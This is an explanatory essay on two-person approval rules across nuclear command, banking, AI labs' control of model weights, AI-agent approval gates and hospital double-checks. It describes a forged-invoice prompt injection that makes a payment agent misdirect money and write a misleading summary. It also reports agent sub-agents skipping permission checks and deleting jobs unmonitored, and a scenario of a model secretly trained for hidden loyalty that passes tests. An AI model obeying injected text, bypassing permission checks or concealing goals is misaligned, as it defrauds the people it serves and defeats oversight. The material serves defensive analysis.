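Like Saltzer and Schroeder, supporters of requiring a second person's consent start from the premise that one person can be mistaken, ill, drunk or reckless. They add that the president is the only person in the system who faces no check for any of these. *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) argued during the war in Iran that President Trump showed many of the psychological characteristics that could lead to unwise use of nuclear weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* notes that past reforms aimed to prevent an unauthorized launch, while current proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike.

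The main objection to requiring a second official is time. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine close to the coast in perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that detection and sending orders would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. The second official might be unreachable, and an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing or cutting off either person. Defenders of the present system worry that an adversary who noticed this might be more tempted to attack.

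This objection is strong for retaliation and weak for a first strike, where the United States usually picks the moment. Most reformers therefore leave retaliation alone, and their bills differ in who must agree to a first strike and to what:

- U.S. Congress' *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (2025) would cut off funds for a first strike unless the president decides on it and the secretary of defense makes a submission to congressional leaders within the seven days before. The Office of Rep. Scott Peters' *Rep. Peters Introduces Bill to Limit the President's Authority* (2025) says the secretary would have to certify that the order is valid and legal.
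- An amendment text from the U.S. Senate (2025) would require Congress to declare war and expressly authorize the strike.
- A later House bill, H.R. 8902, would make the secretary notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war. As its title describes it, this is a duty to inform, and Congress would not have to consent.

Unless they pass first, all three lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

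The secretary's certificate is the closest to an ordinary two-person rule, but it has two weaknesses. It covers only legality, and a lawful strike can still be a terrible idea. The secretary also works for the president, who can dismiss one who refuses and look for an acting replacement who won't. The requirement is still useful because firing a secretary of defense takes time and attracts attention, and a president who has to explain an order to someone who could refuse may reconsider it. But it is much weaker than requiring two officers who are bound by the same rules and can't fire each other. Congress is much more independent, but it is slow, and a public vote would warn the target.

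Under the Senate text, a strike counts as first use unless the secretary and the chairman have confirmed to the president that a nuclear strike on the United States or an ally *has been* made. Read literally, this might include a launch while enemy missiles are still in the air, when time is shortest.

A second official would also protect better against a rash president than against a false alarm. Several times during the Cold War, American warning systems reported attacks that weren't happening. If the president and the secretary hear the same wrong report from the same commander on the same call, both are likely to believe it. More time or a separate set of sensors would help more with false alarms than another vote.

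### Two people in a bank

Banks apply dual control where a single dishonest employee could take a lot quickly. At a typical vault, two employees each know one of two combinations, and the door opens only after both have dialled. They then stay together while they count or move the cash, so that neither is alone with it. Many vaults also have a time lock that keeps the door shut overnight even if both combinations are entered, which protects against a robber who has captured both employees.

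One clerk enters a payment instruction and another releases it, an arrangement banks often call "maker-checker". Anderson's textbook gives a less familiar example, the letter of guarantee, in which a bank promises to cover another bank's loss on a loan. A dishonest borrower has time to spend the loan, because the guarantor learns of the problem only when the lender asks for its money. Anderson recommends dual control for cases like this, where fraud is discovered late.

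Banks also split the cryptographic keys that protect customers' PINs. Two custodians each hold a share that reveals nothing about the key on its own, and they enter their shares separately into a tamper-resistant device that combines them. The payment card industry's data security standard, PCI DSS, requires both split knowledge and dual control when staff handle keys by hand in readable form. Custodians need stand-ins for holidays, but if one person stands in for both, that person has both shares and therefore the whole key.

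### The Clark–Wilson model

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned business practices like these into a model for computer security. Military computer security at the time focused on keeping secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about preventing fraud and error, and so need different controls.

Their model has two main parts. The first, the well-formed transaction, lets users change important data only through approved programs that keep the records consistent. A payment program, for instance, must take the same amount from one account that it adds to another, and nobody may edit a balance in the ledger directly. The second is separation of duty. The system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data, and someone has to certify that the list divides the work properly. Anyone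 who certifies a program or changes its entry on the list must not be able to run it, because otherwise an administrator could give herself permission to carry out both halves of a payment.

The approved programs also write every transaction to a log that users can add to but not alter, and separate procedures check that the books still balance. Clark and Wilson acknowledged that collusion can defeat separation of duty. To counter it, they proposed choosing at random who performs each operation, a measure similar to NIST's rotation of approvers.

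### One payment under two kinds of separation

The list can divide people in two ways. Under fixed separation, some employees only enter payments and others only release them. Under per-transaction separation, an employee may do either job, but never both for the same payment.

Suppose a bank that uses the per-transaction rule must send $480,000 to a customer's supplier. Ana enters the amount and the account number from the invoice. The system marks the payment as pending and records that she entered it. The system blocks her from releasing it, although yesterday she released a payment that Ben had entered.

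Ben now opens the invoice and types the account number himself without seeing Ana's entry. He gets a number ending in 4417, where hers ends in 4471. This independent double-check catches a slip he might have missed if he had seen her number first. The payment goes back to Ana, who corrects it, and Ben then releases it. The program debits the customer, credits the supplier's bank and logs both names.

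If Ben corrects the number himself and the system still lists Ana as the only author, he can change the destination to his own account and release the money alone. A sound system treats any edit as a new entry, cancels earlier approvals and requires someone other than the last editor to release the payment. Stored supplier details need the same protection, because anyone who can change them alone can redirect payments that two people later approve in good faith.

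Fixed separation avoids some of this complexity, and an auditor can check it by reading the list of roles, but it is rigid. If an office has three enterers and three releasers, and only two of them, chosen at random, come to work, there is a 40% chance that both have the same job and no payment can go out. Under the per-transaction rule, any two people can send a payment. But that rule also lets Ana and Ben approve each other's payments all year, which gives each a reason not to annoy the other.

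### What both fields take for granted

Nuclear forces and banks both protect only a short list of actions. The U.S. Air Force tells commanders to minimize the number of people in weapon operations and specifies which panels and drawers need seals. A bank requires two people at the vault, for key custody and for payments above some limit, but lets one teller handle a small withdrawal.

Both rules also assume that the second person understands the task. A missile officer has trained on the same console as her partner, and Ben knows what an invoice should look like. Neither has to judge a kind of action they have never seen.

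The last assumption is that the second person has time to check. A lone launch vote waits at least half an hour for an objection, and a payment can usually wait until somebody has read the invoice. If each check takes Ben five minutes, he can do at most 96 in an eight-hour day. A program that started 10,000 protected actions a day would need 105 approvers working at his pace, or approvers who read much faster.

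## What AI laboratories require of staff who handle model weights

Few employees need to copy a model's weights, and most of them can wait a few minutes for a colleague. In *Frontier Model Security* (2023), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called for "two-party control" of all the systems that developers use to build, train, host and deploy frontier models (the most capable ones). Nobody would have persistent access to critical systems. An employee who needed access would ask a coworker, give a business reason and get it for a limited time.

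Anthropic noted that large technology companies already worked this way, and argued that even small laboratories could do the same. It suggested that governments require the practice of any AI company they buy from. Anthropic was itself still putting the controls in place.

### One request for access, step by step

Two years later, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the procedure for weights. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons such as biological ones. The company first applied it to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution. An employee who needs the weights goes through four steps:

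1. She proves her identity with a physical security key.
2. She gives a justification. This leaves a record and gives the approver something to judge.
3. A second party authorizes the request when she makes it, so the approval concerns this request and not her general trustworthiness.
4. Her permission expires automatically, so a thief who takes over her account next month has to start again.

Anthropic's stated aim is to make a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights. A staff member needs approval for access, but not for each thing she does with it. She can apparently work alone until the permission expires, so this is multi-party authorization without a two-person rule.

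Other controls have to limit what a staff member does while she has access to the weights. The main one is a cap on how fast data can leave the secure environment, which works because the weights fill several terabytes. Copying out two terabytes would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but more than 44 hours at 100 megabits per second. Anthropic has not published its limits, and in 2025 it called the controls preliminary.

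It also hasn't published who may approve a request, whether the requester can choose that person, or what the approver sees besides the justification. Those details largely determine whether the second judgment is independent. An approver who knows the project can tell when a request makes no sense, but she may also be a friend of the requester who wants the work to continue.

The 2025 procedure covers less than the 2023 proposal did. It applies to weights. For changes to sensitive code, Anthropic described "additional reviews on some changes", with Claude helping to review routine changes. The company also said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

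### What changed in 2026

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) and *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), the company requires a second employee to approve access to weights "and other sensitive resources", and requires users of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. It redacted further text about the two-party control in both documents, citing public safety in February and intellectual property in April. Details of any exceptions would be useful to attackers, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from judging how much the second approval adds.

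Anthropic published its next risk report in August. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still listed two-party approval among its ten controls and redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six.

The clearest sign of change is in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on August 31. In a security drive that began in April, the company cut the number of employee and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, though it gave no figures. The post implies that some accounts still had standing access almost three years after the company called for a design in which no person has it, and the word "reducing" suggests that some still do.

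Two-person rules are harder to apply to automated accounts than to human ones. A training job that restarts at three in the morning has to load the weights when nobody is awake to approve it. If the job's account can load them without approval, so can anyone who controls the account.

AI agents make this harder because they can inherit an employee's access. Anthropic acknowledged in April that it occasionally gave its Claude Mythos Preview model relatively sensitive internal access, though not permission to manage access controls. The blogger recounts a case from the August report in which an employee had an agent work on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. The company learned of it from the deletions, since its monitoring didn't cover those agents.

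In the October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic kept a goal it calls "eyes on everything". By January 2027, it wants to have central records of all critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behavior by human and AI insiders. This would help investigators and might deter some thieves, but it wouldn't recover weights that had already been copied.

### The insiders whom the standard leaves out

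Anthropic doesn't claim that ASL-3 protects model weights from "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or who can request time-limited access. The classification depends on access rather than skill, so a highly skilled employee without such access is a basic insider.

| Person | Anthropic's category | What the two-party procedure does |
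|---|---|---|
| Criminal with an engineer's stolen account | In scope | Leaves the criminal with a pending request |
| Employee who can't request access | Basic insider, in scope | Gives him no way to ask |
| Engineer who can request access | Sophisticated insider, out of scope | Makes her persuade or fool a colleague |
| Engineer with standing access | Sophisticated insider, out of scope | Nothing, because she doesn't need to ask |
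| Technician at a cloud provider | Disputed | Possibly nothing, if he can reach the machine directly |

Anthropic therefore doesn't claim strong protection against anyone who can start a two-party request. The second approval is still useful against a dishonest engineer, because she needs a colleague's consent. But Anthropic doesn't have to show that it would stop her, and outsiders shouldn't assume that it would.

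Anthropic added the exclusion in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025, according to the company's list of versions. Claude Opus 4 was released eight days later. When Anthropic announced the ASL-3 safeguards, it named better defenses against more sophisticated insiders as future work. In the April 2026 update, it still described such defenses as needing investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Anthropic has been candid about this gap, but a year is a long time to leave the most obvious use of a two-key rule out of scope.

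### The dispute over cloud providers

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company was breaking its own policy, which lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers Anthropic must withstand. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run data centers that host Claude, and Habryka argued that a senior executive at any of them could give such a team physical access to the machines. He put the chance that one of the three would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at only about 6%, but he argued that Anthropic had promised protection against this type of attacker regardless of how likely an attempt was.

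Jason Clinton, of Anthropic's security staff, replied that the ASL-3 protections applied to cloud environments without exception. Holden Karnofsky, another employee, replied that the May 2025 change had put Habryka's scenario out of scope, because people at a partner company who had access to the systems also counted as insiders.

Habryka said that everyone he had consulted took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own people. He thought the wider reading might cover 2,000 to 3,000 sophisticated insiders, when he had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that so many people at partners had authorized access to weights. He had been thinking of people with that authorization and couldn't say why the policy referred to "systems that process model weights". He said he would argue for clarifying or revising the policy. The February and April 2026 reports repeat the disputed definition.

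Habryka's view of what an ordinary reader would expect is more convincing, though he conceded that Anthropic's interpretation was "not wholly inconsistent". The exchange didn't settle whether the weights were exposed. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including approval of access, but keeps the details private. Those details are important for a two-key rule because a technician who can take the data straight from a server has no reason to submit a request.

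### What known insiders have gone after

In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers. According to the indictment, Ding copied material into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year. Later, while he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google entrance to make it look as if he were at work. The colleague may have thought of this as a small favor, and employees can think of approving a friend's access request the same way.

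In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a company conference room. Officials described it as an effort to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports, citing the Justice Department, that he was not authorized to enter the room. Staff found the device plugged into the back of a television about two days after it was installed. These are allegations, and he has not been convicted.

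Neither case involved weights, so neither shows whether two-party control works. But both show that an insider can look for something valuable that the control doesn't cover. Ding took design files, and a recorder in an executive meeting might pick up training methods that would help a competitor build its own model. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) quotes researchers who concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information generally. A company could reasonably require a second person's approval for access to its most valuable training code, though requiring it for every document would be absurd.

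### RAND's levels and the other laboratories

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, gave the industry a common scale of five security levels, defined by the attackers a system could probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 2 stops opportunistic professionals, and level 3 stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 stops ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking organizations, and level 5 stops their highest-priority operations.

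RAND offered the levels as planning benchmarks, and companies and commentators have since used them to set targets and grade security. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommends a RAND level for each dangerous capability a model might reach. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the frontier companies at roughly level 3. That grade is generous to Anthropic, because RAND counts insiders among the level 3 attackers and Anthropic leaves out the insiders with the best access.

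OpenAI's published procedure resembles Anthropic's. In June 2024, the company wrote that more than one party had to approve access to storage holding its research models' weights, and that permissions for sensitive resources expired unless renewed.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, described a level of protection at which nobody outside the core research team could access raw weights on their own, with exceptions for business need. Exempting the core team presumably spares the people who use the weights most from making constant requests, but they are also the people best placed to steal the weights.

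Under Meta's February 2025 framework, only a small number of experts would have access to a model that posed a critical risk. This restriction applies the principle of least privilege but does not require a second person's approval. None of these documents reports how often an approver refuses a request.

### When the insider runs the company

A two-person rule may restrain a chief executive less than a junior engineer, because the second person may be someone whose salary the executive sets. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worried that the head of an AI company could secretly train a model to serve him. The model would behave normally in tests, and governments and armies might come to rely on it. It could also help train its successors to have the same loyalty. They concluded that internal controls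 have to bind senior executives too.

Two-party control over copying weights would do little to stop an executive from planting a hidden loyalty in a model, because the executive can do that through the training data or the training code without copying the weights. Anthropic's 2023 proposal would have helped more, because it covered the systems used for training.

Anthropic said in its April 2026 update that it couldn't definitively rule out deliberate corruption of training data, and that it expected narrowly targeted backdoors to be especially difficult to catch. Inspecting the finished model may therefore miss tampering, which makes approval beforehand more valuable.

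Anthropic for a time reviewed a representative sample of the data from the later stages of training to check whether it fitted the published constitution that describes how Claude should behave. The review found nothing that other checks had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. Such a sample is much better at finding common problems than planted ones. If someone hid 100 harmful examples among a million, a random sample of 1,000 would have less than a 10% chance of including any. An approver who had to consent to each new source of data would at least know who had added it.

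The second approver only has to check whether the company has disclosed the model's goal, since a hidden loyalty is by definition undisclosed. One objection is that she has no business overruling executives, who are supposed to decide what their models are for, but she doesn't need that power. An executive who wants the model to favor his company's products could still order it, provided that he was willing to say so.

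Protecting an approver's freedom to refuse is harder, because an executive can fire her, much as the president can dismiss a secretary of defense. She would be safer if she reported to the board, or if the company needed consent from two departments whose heads don't depend on each other. Even then, an executive could order an administrator to add a loyal friend to the list of approvers. As in Clark and Wilson's rule for banks, whoever can change the list must not be able to use it. Changes to the list also need a second approval, which should come from someone the executive can't fire.

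Anthropic has a body that might play such a role, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and it approves the choice of reviewers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not requested one for the August report. These powers concern the company's reports on its conduct and don't allow the Trust to approve or block a training run.

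### The cost to research

Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that security "can sometimes interfere with productivity", but expected creative measures to keep the effects small. But in its 2026 security drive, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, paused most new features and delayed some research. Cutting standing access was only one part of that effort, so these figures don't measure how much productivity is lost by requiring a second approval.

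Anthropic has tried to measure how isolated networks and other much stricter security measures would affect productivity. *Previous goals*, an archive of the company's former goals, describes a small mock research environment intended for this purpose. In May 2026 the company was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to test the effect on productivity and planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. It has not published the results.

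For approvals alone, a rough calculation suggests that researchers spend more time waiting than approvers spend reviewing. Suppose 200 researchers each make one request a day, an approver spends three minutes on each request, and the researcher waits 20 minutes for an answer. The approvers spend 10 hours a day in total and the researchers wait for about 67, though they can do other work in the meantime. A team of approvers on call could answer sooner, but they would know less about each project and would have to rely more on the written justification.

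A company could instead let each permission last longer. If it lasted a five-day working week, the 200 researchers would make 200 requests a week instead of 1,000. But someone who took over an account on Tuesday could use its permission until Friday. And if people renewed their permissions every Monday out of habit, the arrangement would hardly differ from standing access.

It would be easier to reduce the number of people who need to request access to the weights. Researchers who only need to send prompts to a model and study its outputs can use an interface that never exposes the weights. Moving 150 of the 200 researchers to such an interface would cut requests by three-quarters and give approvers enough time to read the remaining ones.

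## Who must approve an action that an AI agent starts

An AI agent can propose payments far faster than Ben, the bank clerk, can check invoices. Companies that use agents therefore have to decide which actions need approval and whose approval counts. They usually use an approval gate, which is software that holds a proposed action until another party consents.

### How an approval gate holds a payment

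Suppose an agent takes over Ana's job and reads an invoice for $480,000. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a kind of gate that would handle the payment like this:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, a structured request such as "pay $480,000 to the account ending 4471". It can write the request but has no credential that would release the money.
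2. A program with fixed rules decides how much approval the request needs. Reading a record may need none, while a large payment may need one or several reviewers.
3. The system saves the request, pauses the agent's work and notifies an approval app.
4. Ben opens the app, looks at the details and consents or refuses.
5. If he consents, the app uses its own credential to restart the work, and the payment goes out. If he refuses or doesn't answer in time, it stays blocked.

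AWS warns against leaving step 2 to an AI model that has read the same material as the agent, because text planted in an invoice could cause the model to label the payment low-risk.

The approval step works only if the credentials are kept out of the agent's reach, because an agent with the payment password could skip the approval app. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends using long-lived credentials only outside the agent's context window (the text that the model works from) and issuing short-lived ones for a specific task. Even then, an agent running on an employee's laptop might find a password in a file, so OpenAI also tells companies to test plausible ways around each control.

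### When the agent writes the summary

Ben is busy, so the app shows him a short summary by the agent that reads "Quarterly steel delivery, matches the purchase order, supplier verified." But the invoice is forged and contains hidden text that tells the agent to pay a new account and describe the payment as routine, an attack called prompt injection. The agent complies. Ben approves the payment based on the summary, and the system carries out the agent's request, which sends the money to the new account.

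Say the agent falls for 10% of forged invoices, and Ben would miss 10% of those if he checked the account number against the company's supplier file. Together they would pay 1% of the forgeries. If he read only the summary, he would have almost no way to spot the ones that fooled the agent, so they would pay close to the 10% that the agent would pay alone.

The app should therefore take the amount and destination from the held request itself, and the supplier's usual account from a database that the agent can't edit. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. AWS also recommends showing the agent's reasoning, which may help Ben understand an unusual request, but the agent wrote that too.

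Going back to the invoice isn't enough either, because the forger put the false account number there. Ben needs a source the forger hasn't touched, such as a phone number the company had on file before the invoice arrived. As with Ana's payments, any later change to the request should cancel his approval.

### Whether one person and one agent make two keys

A person and an agent count as two separate approvers if the agent can't act alone and the person judges from separate information. Ben meets this test because he has the supplier file, but an employee who gave the agent its task and then only confirms the result doesn't.

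AWS offers a simple confirmation step for cases where the user is also the approver. This is useful when an agent books a flight, since the traveler knows which day she wants to travel. But if an employee tells an agent to pay her brother's firm and then clicks "Confirm", the same person has both requested and approved the payment.

| What goes wrong | The employee who set the task confirms | A colleague with separate information approves |
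|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the amount | She may notice, if she knows what it should be | He may notice, if he checks the invoice |
| A forged invoice fools the agent | She may see only what the agent reports | He can compare the account with the supplier file |
| The employee uses the agent to steal | Nothing stops her | She has to fool or recruit him |

The agent might refuse an obviously fraudulent request, which would make it a partial check on the employee. But she can reword the request or split it into harmless-looking pieces. If she can also make the payment by hand, a refusal delays her by only a few minutes.

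### A person, another AI or a fixed rule

Some people hold that a human must give the second approval, at least for the gravest decisions. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), which summarizes a bill on military AI, argues that some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide". It says people should make those decisions "regardless of the merits" of AI decision-making, so the argument would still apply even if a model made fewer mistakes than a general. The summary says the decision to launch nuclear weapons should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief", which requires a human to decide but does not require a second person to approve.

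Others would let a different AI give the second approval, mainly for speed. Meta, for example, accepts human approval "or another reliable means of validation" for its riskiest agents. It is researching "oversight agents" for work that runs in the background, where asking a person may be disruptive or ineffective. OpenAI describes "guardian agents" that can quickly evaluate and authorize another agent's access.

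Meta still prefers human approvals and conventional software controls to AI approvers, and OpenAI says that advisory checks, such as a review model, should never be the only protection against effects that "must not occur automatically". One reason for caution is that a forged invoice that fools the first model may also fool the second, and experiments are needed to measure how often different models share such errors. A company can get some of the benefit with less of the risk by letting a second AI block a payment but not release it. The main danger then is that Ben checks less carefully because he expects the AI to have caught any problem.

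The third view is that people shouldn't approve individual actions at all. Steve Tidwell, a director of threat management in the aerospace and defense industry, argues in Security Management's *The Authority Gap* that a person reviewing an agent that handles thousands of data points a second is "a systemic vulnerability rather than a control". He thinks a factory's safety strategy has already failed if it depends on someone noticing a deviation of 0.05 millimetres in a 10,000-line log. He wants people to audit the rules and guardrails instead.

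His own scheme requires more human approval than this suggests. A person at first approves every recommendation a new agent makes, and even a trusted agent needs a supervisor's consent when it attempts something outside its usual pattern. So he disagrees with supporters of human approval mostly about routine actions.

Nobody can get around a fixed rule by persuasion, but the rule stops only what its writers anticipated. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. A spending limit would allow the renewal, while a rule that the agent may pay only invoices somebody has already approved would stop it.

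Changes to the rules, like changes to a list of approvers, need a second approval even where individual payments don't. Otherwise a single administrator could raise the agent's payment limit from $10,000 to $1 million.

Approval can apply to a whole system instead of each action, as in the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the policy as of mid-2026. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development and three must approve it before deployment, with two offices taking part in both reviews. A human decides to deploy the weapon in a particular setting, and it can then operate autonomously. In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if one of these officials asks. A law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of a waiver, which may discourage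 casual use but comes too late to prevent it.

### Meta's "Rule of Two" is about abilities

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sounds like a two-person rule, but the "two" refers to what an agent can do. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs, such as emails from strangers.
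- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

To steal a user's emails through an AI agent, an attacker must get instructions to the agent, and the agent must be able to read the inbox and send its contents out. Removing any one of these three conditions stops the attack.

The invoice agent has all three, since it reads suppliers' documents, sees company accounts and moves money. Under Meta's rule it needs supervision, which one person can provide. But a coding agent that reads only trusted sources can access and change the company's production systems without anyone approving each step. If that agent could reach the model weights, it could copy them without anyone else's consent and still satisfy the Rule of Two.

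Meta says the rule isn't sufficient against other dangers, including agents' own mistakes and excessive privileges. It is a good way to decide when an agent is too easy to hijack, but it doesn't determine who else must approve the agent's actions.

### What the law requires

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act sets a two-person rule for high-risk remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody using such a system may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The system's match does not count as one of the two confirmations, so if a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, two people must still confirm the match before staff act on it.

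The two-person rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone. It also doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. This second exception can apply to many of the agencies most likely to use the technology.

The Act's introductory text allows the system's operator to be one of the two people and says that automatic logs of their separate checks could suffice. Two people can therefore comply by judging the same blurry image one after the other, even though it could mislead them both.

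The rule doesn't apply yet. A 2026 amendment moved the start date for this group of systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the rule covers systems already on the market by then only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

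Governments have so far made statements of principle about human control of nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. The statement isn't a treaty, and it doesn't define human control or require more than one human to make the decision.

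The US defense act for fiscal year 2025 went slightly further. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* states a national policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Replacing the two officers who turn the launch keys with software would plainly conflict with that policy. But Congress included no ban or penalty and didn't say how many people must act.

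Congress may ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill containing this ban in June 2026. By mid-October, the full House had passed its own version of the defense bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

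The Senate draft does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Without that ban, one AI system could both interpret the warning data and rank the targets in a crisis. Its mistakes could then mislead both the president and a second official, just as a false alarm could.

### Which actions need a gate

AWS warns that reviewers will rubber-stamp actions if a person has to approve every one. Its baseline lets agents read data freely, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes and applies stricter approval to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. OpenAI suggests identifying the most consequential action an agent can complete before someone else must make an independent decision. How consequential an action is depends on the size of the harm and how much of it the company can undo.

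If Ben's five-minute check costs $5, one payment in 10,000 is bad, and he catches 90% of the bad ones, the check is worth its cost for payments above about $56,000. If the company could recover 95% of a bad payment, the threshold would rise to about $1.1 million. These figures are illustrative, but they show why an easily reversed action may not need approval even when the sum is large.

An approval limit has to cover the total an agent pays as well as each payment. If only payments above $10,000 need approval, an agent can send $480,000 in 48 payments of $10,000 each without asking anybody.

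AWS also allows a reviewer to approve a pattern of actions once, so that later actions that match it go through without another review. Without limits, this kind of approval gives an agent standing access. AWS recommends limiting each approval to a specific command or resource, and either excluding riskier actions or having reviewers reconfirm them regularly.

Letting agents read everything without approval is harder to defend. OpenAI points out that a disclosure can't always be undone, even though reading changes nothing in the system. An agent that can reach the internet may need approval before it reads customer records, because requiring approval only for outgoing email won't help if the agent finds another way to send the data.

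Companies can make an action easier to undo instead of asking someone to approve it. They can keep backups that the agent can't delete, or hold its payments for a day before releasing them. The delay helps only if a person or a separate program checks the payments during that day.

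## Studies of double-checking in medicine and aviation

The examples so far assumed that Ben catches 90% of the bad payments he checks. Researchers in hospitals and airline cockpits have counted how many errors a second person catches, and the share is often far lower.

### Planted errors on simulated wards

Simulations give the clearest numbers because the researchers know every error they planted. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, gave 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses a simulated patient and planted a wrong dose and a wrong vial. They randomly assigned each pair to give either insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check, or the sedative midazolam, which only one nurse had to check. In the single-check group, 9% noticed the wrong dose and 54% noticed the wrong vial, compared with 33% and 100%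 in the double-check group.

A nurse can spot a wrong vial by comparing its label with the order, but to spot a wrong dose, she has to work out what a patient of that weight should get. Pfeiffer (2020) argued that the first task mainly takes attention and the second takes critical thinking, and that researchers should stop calling both double-checking. Approvals at an AI company also involve both kinds of check. Comparing a destination with a list of permitted machines is easier than judging whether an engineer needs the model weights.

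Specialists disagree about what the trial found. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, treats it as evidence that double checks help catch both errors. A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues counted it as finding no significant association. The odds of catching the wrong dose were five times higher in the double-check group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 28, so chance could explain the difference. Koyama and colleagues also pointed out that nurses may be more careful with insulin than with midazolam, whatever the policy.

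Johanna Westbrook, a health researcher at Macquarie University in Australia, led a larger randomized simulation, which she discusses in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026). Her team ran 41 two-hour sessions with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Each pair of nurses worked through some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double-checks, in random order.

The table compares both simulations with what two checkers would catch if they erred independently and each did as well as a checker working alone.

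| Simulation | Single check caught | Benchmark for two independent checkers | Double-check caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglass, wrong dose | 9% | 17% | 33% |
| Douglass, wrong vial | 54% | 79% | 100% |
| Westbrook, all nurses | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| Westbrook, five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| Westbrook, under five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |

The pairs in the first simulation beat the benchmark, which makes explanations such as extra care with insulin or luck in a small sample more plausible. In the larger simulation, double-checks caught more errors than single checks, but the improvement was only about half of what independent checks would have brought. If every nurse had kept up her usual effort, that result would correspond to an error correlation of about 0.5.

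Correlation can't explain why the pairs in the bottom row did slightly worse than one person checking alone, because two people who miss exactly the same errors do as well as one of them. The difference was small enough to be chance, but the researchers also measured effort directly and found that nurses with under five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. This is the social shirking that Sagan warned about, and it appeared even though the procedure kept the two checks separate.

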